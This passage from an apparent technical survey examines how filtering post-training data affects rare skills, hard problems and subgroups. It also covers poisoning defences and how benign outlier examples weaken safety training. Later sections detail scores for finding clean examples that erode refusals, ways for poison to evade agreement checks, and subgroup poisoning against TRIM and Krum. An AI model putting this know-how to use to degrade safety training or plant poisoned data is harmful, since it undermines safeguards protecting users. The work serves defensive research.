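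The developers also filtered code files. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, to rate 222,066 files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, trained a small model to imitate the ratings, and deleted roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of their files. The rated files were in the most common programming languages, but the filtered collection covers 89 languages, so the small model had to score many files in languages it had probably not trained on. Sabolčec and colleagues found that a quality classifier gave lower scores to unfamiliar human languages, and something similar could happen with programming languages.

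The criteria suit long, well-organised programs. *Seed-Coder* shows a script for an LED display that is mostly a grid of numbers. The pattern in the grid is hard to see until the reader replaces the zeros with spaces and looks at it from a distance. The paper uses this script to argue that human experts are unreliable judges of code, but a language model that reads the grid as a long string of digits may not judge it much better.

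### When a failed attempt counts against the problem

Many developers check problems for reinforcement learning by having a model attempt each one several times. They then drop the problems it always solves, because it has little left to learn from them, and those it never solves, because they may be faulty. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

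| Success rate per attempt | All 3 attempts fail | All 12 fail | All 16 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 89% | 85% |
| 5% | 86% | 54% | 44% |
| 20% | 51% | 7% | 3% |

Whether the filter keeps a valid problem can therefore depend on which model attempts it and how many times. With 16 attempts, the filter would usually delete the problem if the model solves it 1% of the time, and almost always keep it if the model solves it 20% of the time.

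*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a filter designed with this in mind. The developers worked in four steps.

1. Mistral Large 2, an existing model, wrote 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. The developers removed the problems that it never solved and those that it solved most of the time.
2. They trained a model with 24 billion parameters on the remaining problems, using reinforcement learning.
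3. They went back to the entire original dataset and had this stronger model attempt each problem 16 times. Again they removed the easiest problems and the unsolved ones.
4. They removed problems where most of the attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the reference answer, since the reference was then likely to be wrong.

The developers say that Mistral Large 2 alone would probably have discarded many difficult problems as unsolvable. They give no first-pass figure to check this against, and the published counts cover only the stages below.

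| Stage | Problems left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 699,000 | 100% |
| After format filtering | 501,000 | 72% |
| After difficulty filtering | 38,000 | 5% |

Difficulty filtering removed about 92% of the problems that reached it. The counts combine problems that were too easy with those the stronger model never solved, so they don't show how many hard but valid problems the filter removed.

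The format filter removed a whole skill, proof writing, for a different reason. It dropped problems that asked for a proof or had several parts, even sound ones, because the verifier was a rule-based program that could compare only final answers. The 198,000 problems removed at this stage also included incomplete ones and others without a checkable answer, so the number of lost proof problems is unknown. The developers kept multiple-choice questions but rewrote them so that the model had to produce the answer itself.

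### What is missing when only solved problems remain

Developers who build demonstrations from a stronger model's solutions often keep only the correct ones. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, studied what this leaves out. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, attempt 2,500 competition problems. Some came from the AIME, an American contest with numerical answers, and others from olympiads that require proofs.

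Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that had a reference solution, checked each attempt for progress. When an attempt stalled, the system cut it back to the last useful step and inserted a hint in the reasoning model's own style, and the reasoning model continued from there. The first hints only named the next goal. If the reasoning model kept stalling, the hints became more specific, until the strongest ones carried out the difficult step.

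The reasoning model solved 768 problems unaided, completed another 1,362 with hints, and never completed the remaining 370. Keeping only the unaided successes would discard 1,732 problems, 79% of which the model could complete with hints. The model made only one unaided attempt per problem, so it would probably have solved more than 768 with more attempts.

Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on five versions of the data. They tested each model on 90 newer AIME problems and 45 proof problems. Each model attempted every proof problem 32 times, and each attempt was marked from 0 to 7.

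| Training data | Examples | AIME accuracy | Mean proof mark | Proof attempts with a mark of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts, including failures | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 of 1,440 |
| Unaided successes only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| All successes, with or without hints | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| The same, without 121 defective examples | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
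| Also without 219 examples with excessive hints | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

Deleting the failed attempts had little effect on its own, lowering AIME accuracy by 0.7 points and raising the mean proof mark by 0.07. Adding the solutions completed with hints, and removing the defective ones, raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points compared with training on the unaided successes alone, more than chance would easily explain. The mean proof mark rose by 0.11, which could be due to chance (95% interval −0.01 to 0.23).

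The comparison is limited as evidence about filtering because the set with hints is more than twice as large, and there is no control set of the same size. The hints also added knowledge from a reference solution, so the gain comes partly from new information and not just from keeping hard problems. Still, the smaller model could evidently learn something from the problems that the reasoning model failed to solve unaided.

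An outlier filter based on loss would probably remove many of these useful examples. Under the reasoning model's base version, a typical unaided attempt had an average loss of 0.25 per token, compared with 0.38 for a typical solution with hints. The hints made up about 4% of the training tokens but accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the small model's loss at the start of training. The hints were unusual because they supplied steps that the model would not have produced itself.

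Some of the hardest examples were not worth keeping, though. The 219 in the last row of the table needed the strongest hints and still showed no progress. Removing them barely changed the test scores, and the trained model finished more of its proof attempts without getting stuck in repetition (927 of 1,440, up from 820). A loss filter might have caught some of these examples, since heavily hinted solutions are especially improbable.

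### Evidence for dropping the extremes

There is a good argument for removing unsolved problems from reinforcement learning, at least temporarily. Many training methods compare each attempt at a problem with the average of the group. If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and μ is the average reward, the attempt's advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − μ

If one of four attempts at a problem succeeds and earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. Training then makes the successful solution more likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Magistral* reports removing such groups during training for this reason. But a problem that the model can't solve at the start may become solvable as it improves, so the developers later returned to the original dataset with a stronger model. This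 reason for removing problems also doesn't apply to demonstrations, since a model can learn from a correct solution it would never have found.

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that filtering demonstrations by difficulty improved a model trained to fix issues in software projects, such as bug reports. Two stronger models had attempted each issue between 3 and 12 times. Most issues were either always solved or always failed, and Song and colleagues kept only those with both successes and failures. The model trained on this selection solved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real issues, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on a random sample of all the successful attempts.

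This result provides little evidence about hard problems, because both sets contain only successful attempts and so exclude any issue that every attempt failed. The difference probably comes from removing the issues that the stronger models always solved, which the random sample would include. If so, the experiment shows that deleting easy examples helped and that the harder ones that remained were better training data. The gain is also modest, at 18 issues out of 500, and part of it may be chance.

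Many problems are nevertheless at stake. According to Song and colleagues, the four source datasets contain 27,661 issues, and the stronger models solved 14,923 of them at least once, which leaves 46% with no successful attempt. Some of these probably had broken tests, and others were too difficult for the two models. The uneven number of attempts makes these cases harder to tell apart, since three failures are much weaker evidence of a broken test than twelve.

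Song and colleagues also removed successful attempts that ran to more than 100 steps or 80,000 tokens, mainly to avoid running out of memory during training. These attempts accounted for about 5% of the issues that the stronger models solved. In the same data, longer attempts succeeded less often, which suggests that long successes come disproportionately from difficult issues. A length limit set for technical reasons can therefore remove hard, valid demonstrations without anyone judging their quality.

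*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a further check on whether selection favours easy problems. It proposes a way to evaluate reasoning models rather than filter training data, but its selection is similar to a loss filter. Nine models each wrote 16 solutions to every problem. Pathak and colleagues measured the model's confidence in each solution by averaging the probabilities of its least likely tokens, and kept the 10% with the highest confidence.

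Pathak and colleagues then examined how difficult the selected problems were. The problems in MATH500, a mathematics dataset, have official difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Level 5 accounts for 26.8% of the original problems but 21.2% of the selected solutions, while the shares of all the other levels rose slightly. The researchers conclude that the selection stays close to the original mix and is not concentrated on easy problems.

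Their conclusion is fair for their purpose, but the 5.6 points understate the effect on the hardest problems. By calculation, the filter kept about 7.9% of the level 5 solutions and 12% of the level 1 solutions, so a solution to one of the hardest problems was about a third less likely to survive. They also found that 22.3% of the selected solutions came from problems the model solved at most 4 times in 16, and 16.4% from problems it always solved. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common each kind of problem was before selection.

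This check applies only partly to outlier filtering of training data. Each model judged its own solutions, which are fairly probable under that model, whereas a demonstration from a person or a stronger model may be much less probable. The selected solutions were also a mix of correct and incorrect ones, so the results don't show how a filter would treat correct solutions to hard problems.

### Telling a faulty problem from a hard one

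Dropping unsolved problems makes sense when many of them are faulty. A wrong reference answer makes the verifier reject correct solutions and reward wrong ones, and a broken test can reject every correct program. The share of unsolved problems that are faulty depends on the model that does the checking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset has 10,000 problems. Of these, 500 have wrong reference answers that no attempt matches, 950 are hard but valid, and the model solves each of the rest at least once. The filter deletes every problem that the model fails in all 16 attempts.

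| Model's success rate on the hard problems | Faulty problems deleted | Hard, valid problems deleted | Share of deletions that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% per attempt | 500 | 688 | 42% |
| 20% per attempt | 500 | 27 | 95% |

With the weaker model, most of the deleted problems are valid. A developer can test for this by giving a sample of the unsolved problems to a stronger model. If it solves many of them, the original filter was mostly deleting problems because the first model was too weak to solve them.

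Answers that don't match the reference can also help distinguish a hard problem from a wrong reference. They often differ from one another if the problem is hard, but tend to agree if the reference is wrong, as the fourth step in *Magistral* assumes. This rule can fail when a problem invites a particular mistake. For example, a snail climbs a 10-metre wall, rising 3 metres each day and slipping back 2 metres each night. It reaches the top on day 8, but dividing 10 metres by the net gain of 1 metre a day gives day 10. If a model made this mistake in most of its attempts, the filter would delete a valid problem.

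In the Magistral procedure, unsolved problems are removed before this rule applies, so at least one attempt at each remaining problem has matched the reference answer. Such a match would be unlikely if the reference were wrong, unless its mistake was a common one. A developer could therefore set these problems aside for a closer look. Comparing answers from several models would also help, because a single model can repeat the same mistake many times.

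For programming problems, developers can check the tests against existing solutions. The Magistral developers ran every solution on every test and discarded tests on which the outputs did not agree enough. If the solutions agreed with one another but none passed, they assumed the test was wrong and replaced its expected output with the most common one. This method separates broken tests from difficult problems without needing a model to solve the problems. It can still fail if most of the solutions share a mistake.

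If a problem has a written solution, a model can check whether the solution's steps lead to the recorded answer. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that comparing work with a reference can be much easier than solving the problem, and they had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare attempts with reference solutions. This could also recover some proof problems, which a program that compares final answers has to leave out. Because the model's judgement may be wrong, they accepted a solution only if several separate judgements all agreed.

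Checking whether the model's attempts agree can also help a developer who suspects poisoning. If an attacker attaches a wrong answer to an ordinary problem, most attempts will agree on the correct answer and contradict the recorded one. Deleting only such cases would keep problems on which the attempts disagree with each other. An attacker could avoid this check by choosing problems the model cannot solve, where a planted wrong answer is much harder to distinguish from a correct one.

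## What the deletions do to the trained model

Deleting examples of rare skills, dialects and hard problems does not always make the trained model worse, because the model may have learned the same things in pretraining or may learn them equally well from other examples. Few developers have tested this in post-training, so much of the evidence comes from pretraining, image models and federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

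### Measuring the loss

A drop in accuracy, such as the 3.0% after Wan and colleagues' filter, can come from the smaller dataset or from its changed mix. To separate the two with a matched random control, as in *TraceGuard*, a developer can train three models: one on all the data, one on the filtered data, and one on what remains after deleting the same number of examples at random. If A is a model's accuracy, then

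loss from size = A(all) − A(random)
loss from selection = A(random) − A(filtered)

The loss from selection measures the effect of the filter's choices and is negative when those choices helped. The ChatGPT filter for Alpaca, for example, beat random selection overall but gave no advantage in code generation. A subgroup can lose even when the average improves, so developers should calculate both quantities for each subgroup.

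In an invented example, a filter deletes 585 of 10,000 demonstrations, including half of the 200 in a minority dialect. Deleting 585 at random would remove only about 12 of the dialect demonstrations. Models trained on the full, filtered and randomly reduced sets might score as follows on a test in which 2% of the questions are in the dialect.

| Test questions | All data | Random deletion | Filter |
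|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream English | 80.0% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Minority dialect | 70.0% | 69.0% | 50.0% |
| All questions | 79.8% | 79.3% | 78.9% |

The loss from selection is 19 points in the dialect but only 0.4 points overall. On a test of 2,000 questions, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the overall loss would look like noise. The test has only 40 dialect questions, so even if dialect accuracy were reported separately, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 11 points. With 400 dialect questions it would be about 3.4 points, and the loss would be obvious. A developer who wants to know how much a filter reduces accuracy on a small subgroup usually needs a larger test for that subgroup.

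### Memorised examples and larger models

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang's test of Feldman's long-tail theory, estimates how much leaving out each training image would change a network's accuracy on particular test images. Some of the memorised images significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. Deleting them would therefore lower accuracy, most of all on under-represented subpopulations.

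Feldman and Zhang also expect model compression and limited training time to affect how much a model can memorise. If so, a small or briefly trained model should lose less when a filter deletes rare examples, because it would have learned little from them.

Experiments on pretraining data fit this idea. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested five filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the pretraining text for most language models.

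| Filter | Pages it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Those with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Those without too much repeated text | 45.3% |
| English | Those that a language identifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass all of these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Those that also pass a check for duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

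A single training run would not have been a fair comparison. A small dataset needs fewer steps than a large one, and a large model can extract more from the same text than a small one. Mohri and colleagues therefore define the value of a dataset D as the lowest loss that any model size M and number of training steps N can reach on it:

L*(D) = min over M, N of ℓ(A(D, M, N))

Here A is the training procedure, and ℓ is the trained model's loss on three other collections of text: English web pages, educational pages and synthetic articles. They approximated the minimum by training many models of different sizes for different lengths of time.

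For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered data seemed unlikely ever to give as low a loss as training on four of the five filtered sets. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered data eventually gave a lower loss than training on any of the filtered sets, and this happened sooner in larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered data.

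These comparisons show that, for a large enough model, any benefit from the filters' choice of text was smaller than the harm from having less data. They do not show that the filters chose badly, because they do not include random deletion. The DCLM-Baseline filter left only about 14 million tokens, which might be enough to explain why its text did worse. Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and it still did worse than the unfiltered data when the model was large and trained for long enough.

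Models trained on English-filtered data did worse than models trained on unfiltered data, most of which the filter had rejected, even though every test collection was in English. Some of the rejected text was probably misclassified English, and some may have helped indirectly. The tests could not measure what the unfiltered models had learned about other languages, so they may understate the harm from filtering.

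### How far this applies to post-training

The amount of training a model needs to do better on unfiltered data than on RefinedWeb grows quickly with the size of the dataset. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. On the largest sample, the 80-million-parameter model never did better with unfiltered data.

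Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to the full 240-trillion-token archive they had sampled from. They estimate that unfiltered data would outperform filtered data at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure of roughly 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest current pretraining runs. They still expect filtering to be important for web-scale pretraining when computing power is limited.

Post-training usually combines a large model with a small dataset, which is where filtering did worst. But the models have already trained on trillions of tokens, and developers rarely make more than a few passes through the post-training data. Mohri and colleagues trained every model from scratch and say they did not test post-training. Their results make it plausible that a large model can cope with some poor demonstrations, but they don't show how many.

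They also offer a simplified mathematical model of why size matters. It has several separate tasks, each with its own kind of input, and a linear model that can represent only r independent directions. The lowest possible loss, beyond unavoidable noise, is

Σ σⱼ² for j > r

where the σⱼ measure the strength of the directions the data calls for, in descending order. If the tasks have unrelated outputs and equally strong signals, each σⱼ² is proportional to a task's share of the data.

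Suppose the data is 60% ordinary English, 30% junk and 10% examples of a rare skill. A model with room for only two tasks does best by learning the English and the junk and ignoring the skill. Deleting the junk helps this model by making room for the skill. A model with room for three tasks learns all of them, so it gains nothing from the filter. If a filter deletes the rare skill by mistake, it doesn't harm the small model, which had ignored the skill, but the large model no longer learns it. A developer who tests a filter on a small model to save money could therefore miss the damage it does to a large one.

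Real models are not linear, and real junk does not always form a separate task. Still, Mohri and colleagues found something similar when they added pages with shuffled words to the training data. These pages hurt the 15-million-parameter model however many there were. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without, except when they outnumbered the normal text by eight to one. At that ratio, its loss was still falling when training stopped.

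### Why wrong answers are different

Junk text does little harm because it rarely contradicts anything. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough pages say so. They checked how often web pages contradict correct answers in four subjects, including astronomy and college biology, by having GPT-5 mini classify pages that matched keywords from exam questions. For the average biology question, 2.67 pages supported the correct answer and 0.17 contradicted it. The other subjects had similar or larger gaps. This brief check suggests that unfiltered web text does not often teach false answers to such questions.

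A poisoned example often does teach a wrong answer, so these results are no reason to leave poison in the data. They do provide a way to work out when a filter helps. In another simplified model, the trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share among similar training examples. The benefit from filtering, measured as the reduction in loss on the correct answer, is then

gain = −log(p + (1 − p) · b/a)

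where p is the correct answer's share before filtering, a is the share of correct examples that the filter keeps, and b is the share of wrong ones that it keeps. The gain is positive only if b is smaller than a.

Suppose 90% of the examples similar to a rare question have the right answer. If a filter keeps 50% of the correct examples and 31% of the wrong ones, the probability of the right answer rises from 90% to about 94%. If it keeps 5% of the correct examples and 10% of the wrong ones, the probability falls to about 82%. The second case could arise when the correct solutions are hard and the planted answers look ordinary. In both cases the filter could have excellent recall across the whole dataset, because the formula depends only on the examples near the question.

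Under the formula, a filter that keeps 1% of the correct examples and 1% of the wrong ones has a gain of zero, but a model trained on a hundredth of the relevant examples would probably do worse. The formula therefore underestimates the damage to small subgroups.

### Quality thresholds and variety

*FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) tested quality thresholds on instruction data for models that read images and text. The collection combines more than 200 public datasets into 24 million examples. Two language models rated every exchange from 1 to 5 on four criteria: formatting, relevance of the answer, how much the question depends on the image, and how well the image supports the question. Wiedmann and colleagues then trained models with 460 million parameters on the examples that scored above various thresholds and tested them on eleven benchmarks.

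Raising the threshold generally did not improve average performance over training on the full dataset. Requiring high ratings on all four criteria together did not help either, and the full dataset gave the best result.

Differences in ratings between categories may explain this. Mathematics scored lower than the other categories on all four criteria. Exercises in copying text from an image relied heavily on it, as they should, but scored lower on formatting and relevance. Captions scored high on dependence on the image but low on how well the image supported the question, while charts and tables showed roughly the reverse. A filter that requires high ratings on both criteria probably removes many good captions, charts and tables. A threshold of 4 on formatting would remove almost nothing, because 97.2% of the exchanges scored 4 or 5.

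Wiedmann and colleagues limit their conclusion to these ratings, and they cite other work in which more targeted selection improved models. Their comparison also lacks a random control, so it can't separate the effect of losing data from the effect of losing particular categories. But the models were small, and in the Common Crawl experiments small models benefited most from filtering, so larger ones might have lost more.

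They also measured how varied the images in each collection were. The measure starts from embeddings of the images and finds the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the main directions of the data. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

It equals 10 if ten directions vary equally and approaches 1 if one direction dominates. Wiedmann and colleagues compared their collection with three earlier ones.

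| Collection | Examples | Participation ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 3.9 million | 87 | 35.9% |
| The Cauldron | 1.8 million | 129 | 38.9% |
| Cambrian-7M | 7.1 million | 153 | 44.6% |
| FineVision | 24.3 million | 183 | 49.6% |

Accuracy rose with the participation ratio, and The Cauldron did better than LLaVA-OneVision with fewer than half as many examples, though it has three times as many questions because it has several for each image. The four collections also differ in size and subject, so these results can't show that variety was the cause. The model trained on FineVision lagged behind the others for the first few thousand steps, probably because it had more kinds of task to learn, and took the lead only after about one pass through the data, so a short test run would have favoured the narrower collections.

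A developer could calculate the participation ratio before and after filtering, which takes far less compute than training a model. The comparison would detect the loss of a large category but not of a small one. If ten directions each have a variance of 1 and a rare subgroup adds an eleventh with a variance of 0.1, deleting the whole subgroup lowers the ratio only from about 10.2 to 10.

Language filters can make a model look better while narrowing what it knows. Wiedmann and colleagues cite Pouget and colleagues (2024), who studied models that learn to match images with text. Keeping only the English pairs from web data weakened the models' cultural understanding and their performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups, but raised their scores on benchmarks centred on Western countries.

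### Rejecting a whole contributor

In federated learning, a defence against poisoning can exclude everything a person contributes. A server sends the current model w to a group of clients, such as phones. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an updated version wᵢ, and the server combines the changes:

w_next = w + Σ (nᵢ/n)(wᵢ − w)

Here nᵢ is the number of examples that client i holds, and n is the total for the group. The server has no access to the data, so a defence has to work from the updates. Krum picks the update closest to the others, and a variant, Multi-Krum, picks several. Both are outlier filters, but they filter contributors instead of examples.

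Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, tested what this does to honest clients with unusual data. Their attacker wanted an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The training set, CIFAR-10, has no pictures of these planes, so they are rare but valid inputs. The experiment had about 200 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The researchers divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients.

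Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven clients with Southwest pictures, so it excluded the ten honest clients along with the attacker. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted an update from one of the honest clients, but only when several of them were in the same round. If the server chooses ten clients at random from 200, two or more of those ten honest clients are chosen in only about 8% of rounds. Filters based on nearest neighbours likewise keep unusual data only when similar data is present.

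A second experiment measured the effect on accuracy. Wang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients, which gives each about 556 images, and gave one honest client an extra 588 pictures of planes from WOW Airlines, correctly labelled "airplane". They then calculated the accuracy parity ratio:

AP ratio = p_min / p_max

where p_min and p_max are the model's lowest and highest accuracy on any client's data. If the model is right 90% of the time for one client and 45% for another, the ratio is at most 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the model serves every client equally well.

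Krum stopped the attack but also rejected the honest client with the WOW pictures. The shared model classified those planes poorly, and the ratio was lower than with no defence. Without a defence, the model learned from that client, but the attack worked. Another defence, adding random noise to the shared model, caused a similar problem in the Southwest experiment. As the noise increased, accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell more than overall accuracy.

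The client in the second experiment is an extreme case, since more than half of its pictures showed the planes of one small airline. Krum also keeps only one update per round, so it always discards most honest clients' updates, but it discarded those from clients with unusual data round after round. The ratio depends on the worst-served client, so it can reflect harm that an average would hide, but chance can also distort it when a client has little test data.

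Post-training developers could face the same trade-off if they score contributors instead of single demonstrations. Dropping a volunteer for odd-looking demonstrations would also remove the ordinary ones that person wrote. If that volunteer were the only source of some language, the dataset would lose that language too.

### Clean examples that weaken safety training

Some unusual clean examples do harm, which is an argument for deleting them. Companies train their chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken this training even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, tested whether outliers are especially likely to do this. They scored every demonstration in Alpaca and in Dolly by its self-influence:

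Self-Inf(z) = ⟨∇L(z), ∇L(z)⟩

The score is the squared length of the example's gradient, so it measures how strongly one training step on the example would change the model's loss on that same example. High scores went mostly to examples with very short answers. For example, one question asks which Henry Mancini record won the Grammy for record of the year in 1961, and the answer is just "Moon River". More than 90 of the 100 highest-scoring examples had answers this short.

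Guan and colleagues found that short answers were harmful in themselves. After they fine-tuned on 100 random examples with answers under four tokens, the model became much more willing to answer dangerous questions, though its answers were too short to be of much use. They explain this by the earlier finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Refusals usually begin in a predictable way, and training on answers that start abruptly can disrupt that opening.

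To find harmful examples with longer answers, they added a term for the length of the answer a:

Score(z) = log(Self-Inf(z) + 1) + log(len(a) + 1)

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 examples with the highest scores and, as a control, on 100 random ones. A language model rated the harmfulness of the answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. They measured usefulness with MT-bench, a set of 80 general prompts. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.18 for harmfulness and 5.40 for usefulness.

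| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness, Alpaca | Usefulness, Alpaca | Harmfulness, Dolly | Usefulness, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 3.92 | 1.61 | 3.36 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 3.61 | 1.21 | 2.91 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.48 |

The 100 outliers weakened the safety training about as much as 100 openly harmful examples, which gave a harmfulness score of 3.55. The random control rules out the dataset's small size as the cause. An earlier method by He and colleagues (2024), which picks clean examples that resemble harmful ones and differ from safe ones, gave similar harmfulness scores of 3.52 and 3.40. Toxicity detectors scored the outliers much lower than a standard set of harmful examples, so a content filter would miss most of them.

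The outliers also made the model slightly more useful than random examples did, by 0.24 points for Alpaca and 0.57 for Dolly. The Alpaca difference could be chance, since scores varied by about 0.15 between repeated runs. Still, nothing in these results suggests the outliers were poor demonstrations, and deleting them would remove examples at least as useful for training as the average one.

Training only on outliers is different from deleting them from a full dataset. Training on all of Alpaca raised harmfulness by just 0.20 above the original model, and training on all of Dolly raised it by 0.43, even though both datasets contain these outliers. In this setting, removing them could improve safety by about that much at most, if the aim is only to preserve the original model's behaviour. The possible improvement may be larger in other settings. When Guan and colleagues mixed 1% outliers into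 2,000 Dolly examples, the model became significantly more harmful than with random examples alone, and more so with small batches.

Adding safe responses is an alternative to deletion, and as few as five examples consistently reduced harmfulness. Adding more examples from a set that mostly contained refusals helped further, while adding more from a set with more neutral answers sometimes made the remedy slightly less effective. This approach removes no clean data, but developers have to check whether the model starts refusing harmless requests.

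### Deleting what makes a model compliant

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a filter for this kind of harm in *DataShield*. They compared a model before and after fine-tuning on harmless data and found that it could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but was more likely to comply with the harmful ones. Their filter identifies the demonstrations that most increase this tendency, which they call compliance.

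The filter first needs a set of harmful requests, each paired with a response that complies and one that refuses. It averages the hidden activations over the tokens of each response and finds the difference between the two types:

v = average activation for compliant responses − average activation for refusals

This gives a direction at each layer of the model that points from refusing towards complying. The filter picks the layer where that direction best separates the two kinds of response, measured by the share of the variation along v that lies between the groups instead of within them. It then scores each demonstration by how far it would move the model in the compliant direction, and the developer deletes those with the highest scores.

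This filter scores examples against a behaviour that the developer has chosen to avoid, so it is not an outlier filter in the usual sense. It should spare many rare examples that have nothing to do with compliance. A correct solution in an obscure programming language would get a high score only if it shifted the model towards complying, whatever its perplexity.

But with a strict threshold, the filter could remove much of the data that teaches a model to be helpful, including common kinds of request that an ordinary outlier filter would keep. In tests with three models on Alpaca and Dolly, Zhang and colleagues observe that open-ended questions are more likely to weaken safety training and that the responses involved tend to be longer. Open-ended requests, such as those for advice, explanations and ideas, are a large part of what people ask a chatbot, and a helpful answer to any of them is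 an example of compliance.

The two studies also disagree about which examples are harmful. The plain self-influence score flagged very short answers, while DataShield flags long ones. Both could be right, since an abrupt answer may disrupt the start of a refusal, and a long, obliging one may make the model more compliant in general. If so, a filter based on only one explanation would miss some harmful examples and delete harmless ones of the same length as the ones it targets.

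Testing such a filter requires the same random control as any other filter. In the experiments of Guan and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 random examples left the model less harmful than fine-tuning on the full dataset, with harmfulness scores of 1.13 against 1.38 for Alpaca and 1.21 against 1.61 for Dolly. The differences are small, but they suggest that a model can stay safer just because it had less fine-tuning. Some of the apparent safety benefit of a filter that deletes a fifth of the data might come from this effect. Testing usefulness also requires open-ended prompts, because questions with short factual answers would not show whether the model had become worse at giving advice.

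## How deleting genuine data can help the attacker

When a dataset contains poison, deleting clean examples can also make the attack more effective. The risk is greatest when the attacker targets a small subgroup, because that subgroup's clean examples may be the only data that contradicts the poisoned ones.

### A filter that follows the local majority

The subgroup attacks that Jagielski and colleagues study need no trigger string. The attacker adds examples that resemble members of the chosen subgroup but carry a wrong label. The defences the researchers tested include TRIM, a loss filter that runs repeatedly. The defender sets m, the number of examples to discard from a dataset of n.

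1. Train a model on the whole dataset.
2. Compute the loss of every example, including any that an earlier round discarded.
3. Keep the n − m examples with the lowest losses.
4. Train a new model on those examples and return to step 2. Stop when the selection no longer changes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Repeated filtering helps if the first model fits the clean examples better than the poisoned ones. Each round then removes some poison, and the next model fits the clean examples better still. But repeated filtering can also make the model worse. Jagielski and colleagues show this with a simple classifier on artificial data that has three subgroups of 20 examples each, plus 30 poisoned examples in the second subgroup. The classifier leans towards the wrong label in that subgroup, so the clean examples there have higher losses than the poisoned ones. TRIM discards them, and the next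 classifier is even more wrong about the subgroup. SEVER, a filter that removes examples according to statistics of their gradients, gave similar results.

TRIM, which discards the examples with the highest loss, can delete clean data when poison makes up most of a subgroup. As a simplified calculation, suppose a subgroup has 20 clean examples and 30 poisoned ones with the same wrong label, and the model gives each label a probability equal to its share of the subgroup. The wrong label then has a probability of 0.6, so each poisoned example has a loss of about 0.51 and each clean one about 0.92. If TRIM discards 30 examples, it removes all 20 clean ones and ten of the poisoned ones. The next model trains on a subgroup that contains only poison, so the clean examples have very high losses and TRIM never restores them. With 15 poisoned examples instead of 30, the losses are about 0.85 for the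 poisoned examples and 0.56 for the clean ones, so TRIM, set to discard 15, removes all of the poison and no clean examples.

The outcome therefore depends on which label has the majority in the subgroup. If an earlier quality filter has already deleted some of the subgroup's clean examples, the attacker needs fewer poisoned examples to gain that majority.

### A theorem about small subgroups

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a general limit, using a simplified version of Feldman's mixture of common and rare subpopulations. The data consists of k non-overlapping subgroups, and each example has one of two labels. The learner knows which subgroup each example belongs to, and it gives every member of a subgroup the label that makes the fewest errors on that subgroup's training examples alone. They call such a learner locally dependent.

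For any dataset D of n examples from such a mixture, there is a poisoned set D_p of at most n/k examples such that every learner A of this kind satisfies

Pr[A(D ∪ D_p) = A(D)] < 1/2

A small number of poisoned examples is enough to make the learner more likely than not to end up with a different classifier. The proof uses the smallest subgroup, which has at most n/k examples. If the poisoned set contains a copy of each of them with the opposite label, the two labels are equally common, and the learner cannot distinguish the original examples from the poisoned ones. A filter that runs before training can delete either half, but it also has no basis for choosing between them.

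If the smallest subgroup has a share α of the distribution, fewer than 2αn poisoned examples are enough with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−αn/2). For 1,000 examples in five subgroups, the smallest with a share of 1%, the first bound gives 200 poisoned examples and the second gives 20, with a probability above 99%. (The exponent looks slightly too large, since the usual form of the inequality behind it gives exp(−0.386αn). The probability in this example is above 99% anyway.)

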